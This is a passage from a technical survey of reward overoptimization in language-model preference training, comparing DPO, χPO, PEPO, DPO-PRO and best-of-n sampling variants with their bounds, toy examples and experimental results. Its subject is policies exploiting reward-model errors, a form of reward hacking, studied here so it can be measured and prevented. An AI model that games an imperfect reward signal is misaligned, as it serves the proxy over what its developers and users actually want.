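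The coefficient also limits how much a reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes. If the root-mean-square error is ε on the reference model's responses, the average error on the policy's responses is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With an ε of 0.1, the bound is 0.2 when the coefficient is 4, and 1.0 when it is 101.

Guarantees for preference training compare the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with a target policy $\pi^*$. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward and $n$ the number of comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the guarantee for DPO in the first form below. Pessimistic methods aim for the second. The symbol ≲ omits factors for the range of rewards and the size of the policy class.

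$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\max_\pi C^\pi}{n}} \qquad\qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}}$$

The DPO bound takes a maximum over every policy the model could represent, because training might end at any of them. One policy that the data cover very poorly therefore makes the bound useless, even if nobody wants that policy. The pessimistic bound depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match.

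That policy can be the reference model, whose coefficient is 1. Under the bound, training can then make the model worse than its starting point by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. If a better policy has a coefficient of 4, matching it with the same accuracy takes four times as many comparisons.

Pessimism doesn't make the data useful farther from the reference model. The coefficient is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so a policy 8 nats from the reference model has a coefficient of at least about 3,000. The pessimistic bound provides little information unless the coefficient is well below $n$, which requires a KL below $\log n$. Aouad and colleagues derived nearly the same limit on KL with a different argument.

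### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, builds the chi-squared divergence into the DPO loss. Write $z$ for the probability ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Many penalties for distance have the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(z)]$ for some convex function $f$. When the policy is optimal under such a penalty, the reward satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'(z) + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

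For KL, $f(z) = z\log z$ and its derivative is $\log z + 1$. The constant cancels when the loss compares two responses, which leaves the log-ratio used in DPO. For the chi-squared divergence, $f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2$ and the derivative is $z-1$. This penalty alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward no longer holds. χPO therefore adds the two penalties, and the derivative becomes $z + \log z$:

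$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta\,(z_l + \log z_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the full method also clips the difference inside σ to $[-2R, 2R]$, so a pair that reaches either limit no longer affects training.

The added $z$ limits how much more likely any response can become. The ratios average 1 over the reference model's responses, so at least one response to each prompt has a ratio of 1 or less, and its $z+\log z$ is at most 1. No other response can have a reward more than $R$ higher, so $z+\log z$ is at most $1+R/\beta$ for every response. When $z$ is above 1, $\log z$ is positive, so $z$ can't exceed $1+R/\beta$. With the KL penalty alone, the same argument shows only that $\log z$ is at most $R/\beta$, and the ratio can reach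 $e^{R/\beta}$.

| β, with $R = 1$ | Largest ratio under χPO | Largest ratio under KL alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |

A policy's KL from the reference model can't exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. With a β of 0.1, the optimal χPO policy is therefore at most 2.4 nats from the reference model, and halving β raises this limit by less than 0.7 nats. With an ordinary KL penalty and normally distributed rewards, halving β quadruples the KL. The χPO limit also restricts improvement when the rewards are accurate. Under Aouad and colleagues' bound, a policy within 2.4 nats can gain at most 2.2 standard deviations of reward.

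The chi-squared penalty also grows fast enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. A policy with coefficient $C$ can benefit from errors of up to about $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, while the penalty grows like $\beta C$. The difference, $\varepsilon\sqrt C - \beta C$, never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/4\beta$, however far the policy moves. A KL penalty may grow only with the logarithm of $C$, so errors can outweigh it when $C$ is large.

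### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues compare the two losses on one prompt with four possible responses. One is common and decent, one is rare and excellent, one is rare and bad, and one is common and bad. The reference model produces each rare response with probability $1/2n$, so a dataset of $n$ comparisons may contain neither. The probabilities below are for $n = 100$.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | True reward | Wrong reward function |
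|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoy | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Only these two reward functions are possible, and they differ only in which rare response is good. About 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, so both functions fit their labels equally well. Suppose training settles on the wrong one. The next table shows the exact optimal policies under it. Always giving the decent response would earn 0.5, and the reference model earns 0.26.

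| β | DPO: probability of the decoy | DPO: average true reward | χPO: probability of the decoy | χPO: average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 100% | 0.00 | 81% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 24% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.36 | 1% | 0.31 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference model when β is 0.1 or less, because the decoy's apparent reward of 1 outweighs its tiny starting probability. At a β of 0.1, DPO also makes the decent response less likely than it was before training, although that response appears in the data and usually wins. χPO stays well ahead of the reference model for β from 0.01 to 0.5, but it still fails when β is small enough, and DPO does slightly better at the larger values of β.

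A well-chosen β would let DPO succeed in this example, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt with a small reward difference that a policy can exploit only if β is small. No single β then works for both prompts. With n comparisons, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, while χPO's shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons halves $1/\log n$ but divides $1/\sqrt n$ by ten.

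### Training χPO for more epochs

Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, in separate runs of one, two and four epochs. GPT-4o compared each final model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. The table gives average win rates over three seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
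| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally after one epoch at the usual β of 0.05, and χPO's advantage grows with further training. In two-epoch runs evaluated every 250 steps, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO improved during the first epoch and leveled off in the second. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β.

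This is some of the most direct evidence that changing the loss can reduce the harm from stopping late, but χPO's win rate still fell by 8 points between two and four epochs at a β of 0.05. The published results don't include the reference model's win rate, so it is unclear how much of χPO's gain over that model remained.

The χPO runs also had extra tuning, because plain χPO could be unstable when the ratio $z$ became very large. The researchers raised the ratio to a power and changed the weight of the logarithm, choosing both settings with a small search. At a β of 0.05, the chosen settings differed between the one-, two- and four-epoch runs, so those three rows are a poor test of how one configuration behaves with longer training. The settings stayed the same at a β of 0.005, where χPO held steady while DPO collapsed. Most runs seem to have used the fourth root of the ratio, which is easier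 to train with but allows much larger ratios than the limits in the table above.

### Adding a supervised term

A simpler way to keep probability on familiar responses is to add ordinary supervised training to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The new term, weighted by α, rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. It can distinguish policies that have the same DPO loss, such as A and B in the earlier three-response example, where B moved most of its probability to the unseen response. The average log-probability in the new term is −1.5 for A and −3.5 for B, so the combined loss favors A.

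According to Huang and colleagues, three groups proposed versions of this method in 2024. It is based on a game in which a policy is chosen to earn high reward and an opponent picks the least favorable reward function that still fits the data. Choosing the policy first gives a pessimistic guarantee for general classes of reward functions, but the combined loss comes from choosing the reward function first. The two orders are guaranteed to give the same answer only if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. Classes of neural networks of a fixed size generally aren't convex.

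In the four-response example, the supervised term can't break the tie between the two reward functions. They differ only in that the rewards of the excellent response and the decoy are swapped, and the reference model gives those two responses equally often, so the term has the same value for both functions. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, which gives each rare response a reward of 0.5, the combined loss would be lower for it than for either of them. With a β of 0.1, the policy would then give the decent response 97% of the time.

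This counterexample uses a class of two functions and assumes that ties break the wrong way. It proves that the guarantee doesn't hold for every non-convex class, but a large network may behave more like a convex class than this example does. The counterexample also doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

### When other models wrote the responses

χPO's measure of coverage depends on the reference model having written the labeled responses. Many datasets, such as UltraFeedback, don't meet this condition. A high ratio to the reference model then no longer means that the data are scarce.

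Barla and colleagues show how this can make χPO fail in a problem with three actions. The best action made up 93% of the data, but the reference model chose it only 0.025% of the time. They set β to 0.001, and the actions' average rewards differed by at most 0.5. If the fitted rewards match those averages, the optimal χPO policy can choose an action at most 501 times as often as the reference model does, so it chooses the best action at most 12.5% of the time, no matter how many comparisons it is trained on. χPO also failed on this problem in their experiment.

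Their alternative, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), uses disagreement between models as the sign of scarce data. It splits the dataset into $L$ separate parts and trains a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the frozen model, on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. When the model answers a prompt, a response's probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any adapter gives it:

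| Response | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Adapter 2 likes the third response almost as much as the first, but adapter 1 doesn't, so the combined policy rarely gives it. Separate data make it less likely that all the adapters share an error. (The theoretical version also adjusts each adapter's probabilities by a factor that depends on the prompt.)

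Barla and colleagues prove a pessimistic guarantee for PEPO that doesn't require knowing who wrote the responses. The proof covers the tabular case, in which the policy can set the probability of each response to each prompt separately. It requires about $3.5\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ adapters, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and possible responses, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 200-token responses and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is more than 14,000 adapters. The experiments used two to four, so the theorem can't directly explain their results.

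On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rates against the starting model rose and then leveled off over several epochs, without the decline that the same models showed under DPO. Llama-3.1-8B needed three adapters for this, and Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B needed two. More adapters made the 7B models worse, since each adapter then had less data. The paper also reports good results with Yi-34B.

The leveling off is encouraging, but counting epochs overstates how much longer PEPO can train than DPO. With three adapters, each one trains on a third of the data, so six epochs of PEPO give each adapter as many updates as two epochs of DPO. The comparison does still test repeated exposure to the same pairs, because each adapter goes through its own data six times. The experiments used one seed.

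Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised term, using each method's best epoch. The results therefore measure peak performance, not how well the methods tolerate extra training.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO takes more compute to run. Exact sampling draws a response from one adapter and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum probability across adapters divided by that adapter's own probability. In the example above, this accepts 65% of draws. In the experiments, acceptance fell toward zero as training continued and the adapters diverged. Answering the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 took about 80 hours on one A100 GPU. A less strict rule, based on the adapters' average probability minus a small multiple of their standard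 deviation, took about 4 hours.

The main experiments instead applied the minimum to each token, which took about 1.25 hours. This method still requires running every adapter for every token, although the adapters share the base model and each adds only about 0.5% to 1.5% to its parameter count. PEPO also doesn't produce a single trained model, so it suits the last stage of training better than an intermediate one.

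### When the labels themselves are wrong

The guarantees for χPO and PEPO assume that labels follow the true reward through the Bradley-Terry formula, so that more data eventually removes the errors. DPO-PRO, the DPO variant from Kim and colleagues, addresses persistent errors in the labels. It uses distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst case within a range of possible data. If a share $q$ of labelers prefer the first response, DPO-PRO considers every share within $\sqrt{\delta q(1-q)}$ of $q$, where δ is a setting, and uses the one that gives the current policy the highest loss.

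Suppose δ and β are both 0.1. For a pair with 70% agreement, the worst-case share is 55.5%, which reduces the best margin from 8.5 to 2.2. For a pair with 60% agreement, the range extends below one half, so the best margin is zero and the policy learns no preference. DPO-PRO does not address coverage, because an unseen response appears in no pair. It therefore gives policies A and B the same loss, as DPO does.

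Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use the chi-squared divergence for proxies that stay imperfect even with unlimited data. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ on the reference policy's behavior. For single responses, and with gains measured in standard deviations over the reference model's responses, their bound becomes

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C^\pi-1)}\right)$$

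With a correlation of 0.8 and a coverage coefficient of 2, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees some real improvement. A team could estimate the correlation before training by having people rate some of the reference model's responses. But at 5 nats from the reference model, the coefficient is at least 148, and the proxy gain would have to exceed 7.3 standard deviations. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy at that distance can't achieve such a gain, so the bound is useful only when the policy stays close to the reference model.

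### Choosing β without knowing the peak

χPO's guarantee depends on β. Without its constants, the bound on the shortfall is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} \;+\; \beta\, C^{\pi^*} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The first term comes from the limited data, the second from constraining the policy too much, and the third from overoptimization. The best β is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, but nobody knows the reward error or which well-covered policy is worth matching. Huang and colleagues prove that, in one setting, a single β works for every comparison policy, but they say they don't know how to find it from the data. Choosing β in proportion to ε alone doesn't require knowing the coverage coefficient, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of that coefficient.

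Choosing β therefore brings back part of the stopping problem, but a wrong guess can do much less harm. If β is too large or too small by a factor of two, the last two terms of the bound together grow by 25%. In the one-epoch summarization runs, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.005 lowered χPO's win rate by 6 points and DPO's by 41. As with an ordinary KL penalty, a β that is too large is safer than one that is too small. PEPO's guarantee doesn't require the coverage coefficient, but its users must choose the number of adapters, which also affected how well it held up.

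The constants left out of these bounds can be large. The bound for χPO contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is 7.4 when $R$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $R$ is 5. When one response is much better, almost everyone prefers it, so it is hard to tell from the labels how much better it is. Viano and colleagues avoid the exponential factor by adding ratings that measure the gap between the two responses. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Huang and colleagues prove that in this case no method can guarantee good results from coverage of the target policy alone.

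### Guarantees for the end of training

The theorems apply to the policy that exactly minimizes the loss, not to earlier checkpoints. A run can produce worse policies before it reaches the minimum, or never reach it. The guarantee for χPO also requires every policy in the class to have a bounded implicit reward, but the loss doesn't enforce this bound. The loss is computed only on stored responses, and clipping their scores doesn't stop an unseen response from becoming far more likely than the bound allows. Checking the bound directly would require comparing the probabilities of all possible pairs of responses.

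Because of this gap, the decline in the four-epoch χPO runs has at least two possible explanations. The β of 0.05 may have been too small, so that the minimizer was worse than earlier checkpoints, and a larger β would help. Or training may have moved probability to responses that the loss was never evaluated on, in which case a larger β might not be enough.

Huang and colleagues also analyze a version of RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, which would address the second problem. It trains a separate reward model and subtracts roughly $\beta z$ from the reward of each response the policy generates. Unseen responses then incur the penalty as soon as the policy starts to produce them, and the guarantee no longer requires a bound on implicit rewards. Unlike χPO, however, this method requires a reward model and sampling during training, and their experiments tested only χPO.

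## Best-of-n: selecting samples instead of training

Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring of n samples without changing the model's weights, so n controls the amount of optimization, as training steps or β do in the other methods. It can still overoptimize, because as n grows, the highest-scoring sample is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. But choosing the wrong n usually does much less harm than choosing the wrong length for a training run.

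### Distance grows with the logarithm of n

Rank all the responses the reference model might give to a prompt by their proxy reward, and let $u$ be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of n draws lies below $u$ only if every draw does, which happens with probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's percentile is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, where a single draw has a density of 1. The KL divergence from the reference model is the average logarithm of this density:

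$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of n draws. The best of 10 is 1.4 nats from the reference model, the best of 100 is 3.6, and the best of 1,000 is 5.9. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is otherwise only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives only two answers, equally often, always picking the same one is 0.69 nats away, however large n is.

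Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-n followed a different curve from the one for reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as before, and separately fitted coefficients,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

They settled on this form using values of n up to 1,000, then ran a new experiment up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the results well. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$. Dividing the reward at $d$ by the reward at the peak makes both coefficients cancel:

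$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = 1 - \left(\frac{d}{d^*} - 1\right)^2$$

Suppose quality peaks at n = 100.

| n | KL (nats) | Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 1.51 | 0.74 |

Doubling n from its best value loses about 1% of the gain, and multiplying it by ten loses about 8%. Any n from about 14 to 1,400 keeps at least 90% of the gain. For a PPO run that peaks at 1,000 steps, the equivalent range was only 590 to 1,480 steps.

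At 1.5 times the distance where its gain peaks, best-of-n loses 25% of that gain, compared with 11% for PPO. But best-of-n needs almost 100 times as many samples to go that far past its peak, while PPO needs only 1.5 times as many steps.

A poor reward model also leaves less room to raise n past its best value. If the peak is at n = 4, n = 8 loses 14% of the gain, and by n = 40 the results are worse than the reference model's.

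### What selection costs

A developer who finds that n was too large can lower it, and the change takes effect with the next response. The developer doesn't need to restore an earlier checkpoint, because best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer can also choose n separately for each prompt, for example by drawing more responses to difficult questions, whereas a trained policy uses the same weights for every prompt.

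At n = 100, best-of-n generates and scores 100 responses for each one it shows, for as long as the product is in use, whereas a training run does most of its computation once. This extra computation discourages overshooting, because someone would have to choose a value as large as n = 10,000 deliberately.

Best-of-n may also have a lower ceiling than reinforcement learning, which eventually reached a higher gold score in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

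### How often the curve can turn

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile $u$. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then a weighted average of $Q$:

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this to argue that as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. That would make the best n much easier to find, because once quality started to fall, increasing n further could not restore it.

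The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose responses are good (true reward 1) between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy reward and again in the top 0.01%, and bad (true reward 0) everywhere else. The expected true reward rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 6. It falls to 0.06 at n = 500, when the selected response is usually a bad one between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and recovers to 0.99 at n = 50,000.

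According to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), $V(n)$ can't change direction more often than $Q(u)$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ has at most one peak, so it is safe to stop at the first $n$ where another sample doesn't help. If $Q$ never falls, increasing $n$ never lowers $V$.

Both results depend on a part of the distribution that ordinary tests barely cover. At n = 64, half of the winners come from roughly the top 1% of responses, so a reward model can rank the other 99% correctly and still make best-of-n worse. A defect in the top 0.01% can affect up to 1% of the winners at n = 100 and up to 63% at n = 10,000. A curve that is still rising at the largest n tested is therefore weak evidence about larger n.

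When n is very large, the result depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues show that if the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it, best-of-n keeps improving when the errors are normally distributed and plateaus when they have exponential-type tails. With heavy tails, quality eventually returns to the reference model's average, much as in the catastrophic case that Kwa and colleagues described. If the errors vary most on bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than random selection even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where this kind of error made quality decline, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

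Declines were uncommon with real reward models. The researchers scored 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks with four reward models, and none showed a statistically clear decline when the models received both question and answer. When the researchers withheld the question from one model, its peak accuracy on the harder benchmark moved from n = 64 to n = 4, and accuracy then fell by 6 points by n = 256. In a wider test of 65 combinations of task and reward model, the few failures all involved writing code. That test had only 32 responses per prompt, so it couldn't detect declines beyond n = 32.

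For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for when wrong answers start to win. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, those of wrong answers have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and both are normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly $n^\star$ draws, where

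$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If the means differ by 1 and $\sigma_c = 1$, $n^\star$ is about 260 when $\sigma_w = 1.3$ and almost 3,000 when $\sigma_w = 1.25$. The formula explains why the turn occurs, but small errors in the estimated spreads change $n^\star$ too much to choose n from the formula alone.

### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

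Soft best-of-n also draws n responses and scores them, but picks the winner at random, choosing response $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, a λ of 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and a λ of 3 gives 95%, 5% and 0.2%. At λ = 0 the method returns an ordinary sample from the reference model, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

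For a fixed λ, a larger n soon stops mattering. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and $R$, Aminian and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda R}}$$

This never exceeds $\lambda R$. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$, the limit is 2.98 nats at $n = 1{,}000$ and 3 nats at any larger $n$. As $n$ grows, the method approaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective with a penalty coefficient of $1/\lambda$. The developer no longer has to worry about $n$, but that solution may lie past the peak, so $\lambda$ still has to be chosen.

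Aminian and colleagues also compare limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy. The limit for best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. The limit for soft best-of-n uses a smaller quantity, a weighted average of the errors, but adds a term because the method sometimes returns lower-scoring responses. Smoothing therefore makes most sense when the reward model is poor. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, and a language model judged the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline.

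Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, is best-of-n with a random number of draws, sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and increased by one so that there is always at least one response. When proxy rewards are converted to percentiles, it closely approximates the exact RLHF solution, with KL at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average proxy reward. A developer can use it to preview policies with different penalty coefficients without training any of them. It has no built-in protection against overoptimization, because increasing μ keeps shifting selection toward the highest proxy scores.

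### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for setting n, λ or μ. It first needs a calibration set of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It replaces each proxy reward with its percentile, which gives an estimate of $Q(u)$. It then looks for the setting at which a small increase would no longer change the expected true reward. For best-of-n, it treats n as a continuous number and solves

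$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

by a standard method such as bisection, then rounds to a whole number. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the λ at which the true reward and the proxy percentile of the selected response are no longer correlated within a set of draws.

In a toy example from the paper, $Q(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so true quality peaks around the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward is then proportional to $n/\big((n+12)(n+13)\big)$, which peaks at $n = \sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5, with 12 and 13 tied for the best whole number. At n = 100, only 17% of the peak gain over a single sample remains, and at n = 156 none does. The curve Gao and colleagues fitted, with the same peak, would keep about 75% at n = 100. How well best-of-n tolerates a large n therefore depends on how bad the top-scoring responses are.

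The researchers also tested a deliberately flawed proxy by generating 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversing the proxy's ranking among the top few percent. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ still beat best-of-n by about 10% from n = 50 onward.

In a more realistic test, they trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where best-of-n declined, tuning n or μ made it possible to stop at the peak, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak without declining at larger n. When the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best λ was zero, which means not using the reward model.

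All of this tuning relied on true rewards or a gold model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge could supply the calibration scores, but the choice of n would then depend on how accurate those scores are. Among 2,000 randomly chosen responses, only about 20 fall in the top 1%, and those largely determine whether n = 100 is too high. Labeling the responses that would win at several values of n is more efficient. Soft best-of-n is harder to tune because the guarantee of a single peak doesn't apply and the researchers found the calculation numerically unstable.

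Gui and colleagues split the prompts in half to avoid fitting n to noise. They use one half to check whether the four highest-scoring of the 32 responses are worse than average and, if so, to choose a cap on n. They then test on the other half whether the cap helps. Their check and the reward model's ranking accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a cap would help.

### Pessimistic sampling

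Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a paper that shares three authors with the one on χPO, ask how good best-of-n can be with an ideal n. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, $R$ the largest possible reward, and $C$ the coverage coefficient of the policy that best-of-n is trying to match. Apart from constants, the shortfall is at most

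$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term shrinks with more draws because a good response is more likely to be among them. The second grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was, which magnifies the reward model's errors. On some constructed problems, the shortfall does grow this way, so the second term isn't just a loose estimate.

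With the best n, the shortfall of best-of-n scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while that of the best possible method is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, leaving out the other factors. Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method when the policy it should match doesn't make any response vastly more likely than the reference model does. Questions with right and wrong answers are the main example. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the ideal policy makes each correct answer ten times as likely, and a few dozen draws will almost always include a correct answer.

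Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty behind χPO when the model answers, without training it. For a chosen β, it works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the weights $w_i = \max(0,\,(r_i - t)/\beta)$ average 1.
3. Go through a set of N draws and accept each response with probability $w_i\beta/(R-t)$. Return the first one accepted, or an ordinary draw if none is.

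Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, with $R = 1$ and β = 0.2. The threshold is 0.4, which gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method accepts the top response whenever it comes up, accepts the one scoring 0.6 a third of the time, and rejects the other two. It therefore returns the top response 75% of the time and the one scoring 0.6 the other 25%.

With InferenceTimePessimism, drawing more samples improves the estimate of the threshold but doesn't make the selection greedier. If the threshold is accurate, no response can become more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference model. Suppose the response that the reward model scores highest is a bad one that the reference model gives once in a million times. Best-of-n with a million draws returns it 63% of the time. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, InferenceTimePessimism returns it at most about 11 times in a million.

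The shortfall has the same three-part upper limit as χPO's, and the limit holds for every sufficiently large N. Huang and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic, but quality can still fall somewhat as N grows, as long as the shortfall stays within the limit. The developer still has to choose β, as with χPO.

They tested both methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, drawing up to 8,192 responses per question. Best-of-n used all 8,192, while InferenceTimePessimism had the advantage of using its best β. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-mini, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

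| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. On the other benchmarks, many differences were too small to be statistically clear. Even 8,192 draws with no tuning usually beat the reference model.

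Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-n depends on how one measures success and reward-model error. If the goal is a high win rate, and the reward model's error is the share of pairs it ranks wrongly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one, so giving terrible responses 1% of the time lowers it by at most one percentage point. A developer who worries about rare but serious failures therefore has more reason to prefer the chi-squared method.

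Even for win rates, too large an $n$ leads to overoptimization. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalizes only the probability above a chosen multiple $M$ of the reference model's. They prove that its performance doesn't decay as $n$ grows.

### Choosing caution prompt by prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the degree of pessimism for each prompt. Their method looks at how the highest proxy rewards are spread out, using the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. If $r_{(1)}$ is the highest of the scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate from the top $K$ is

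$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

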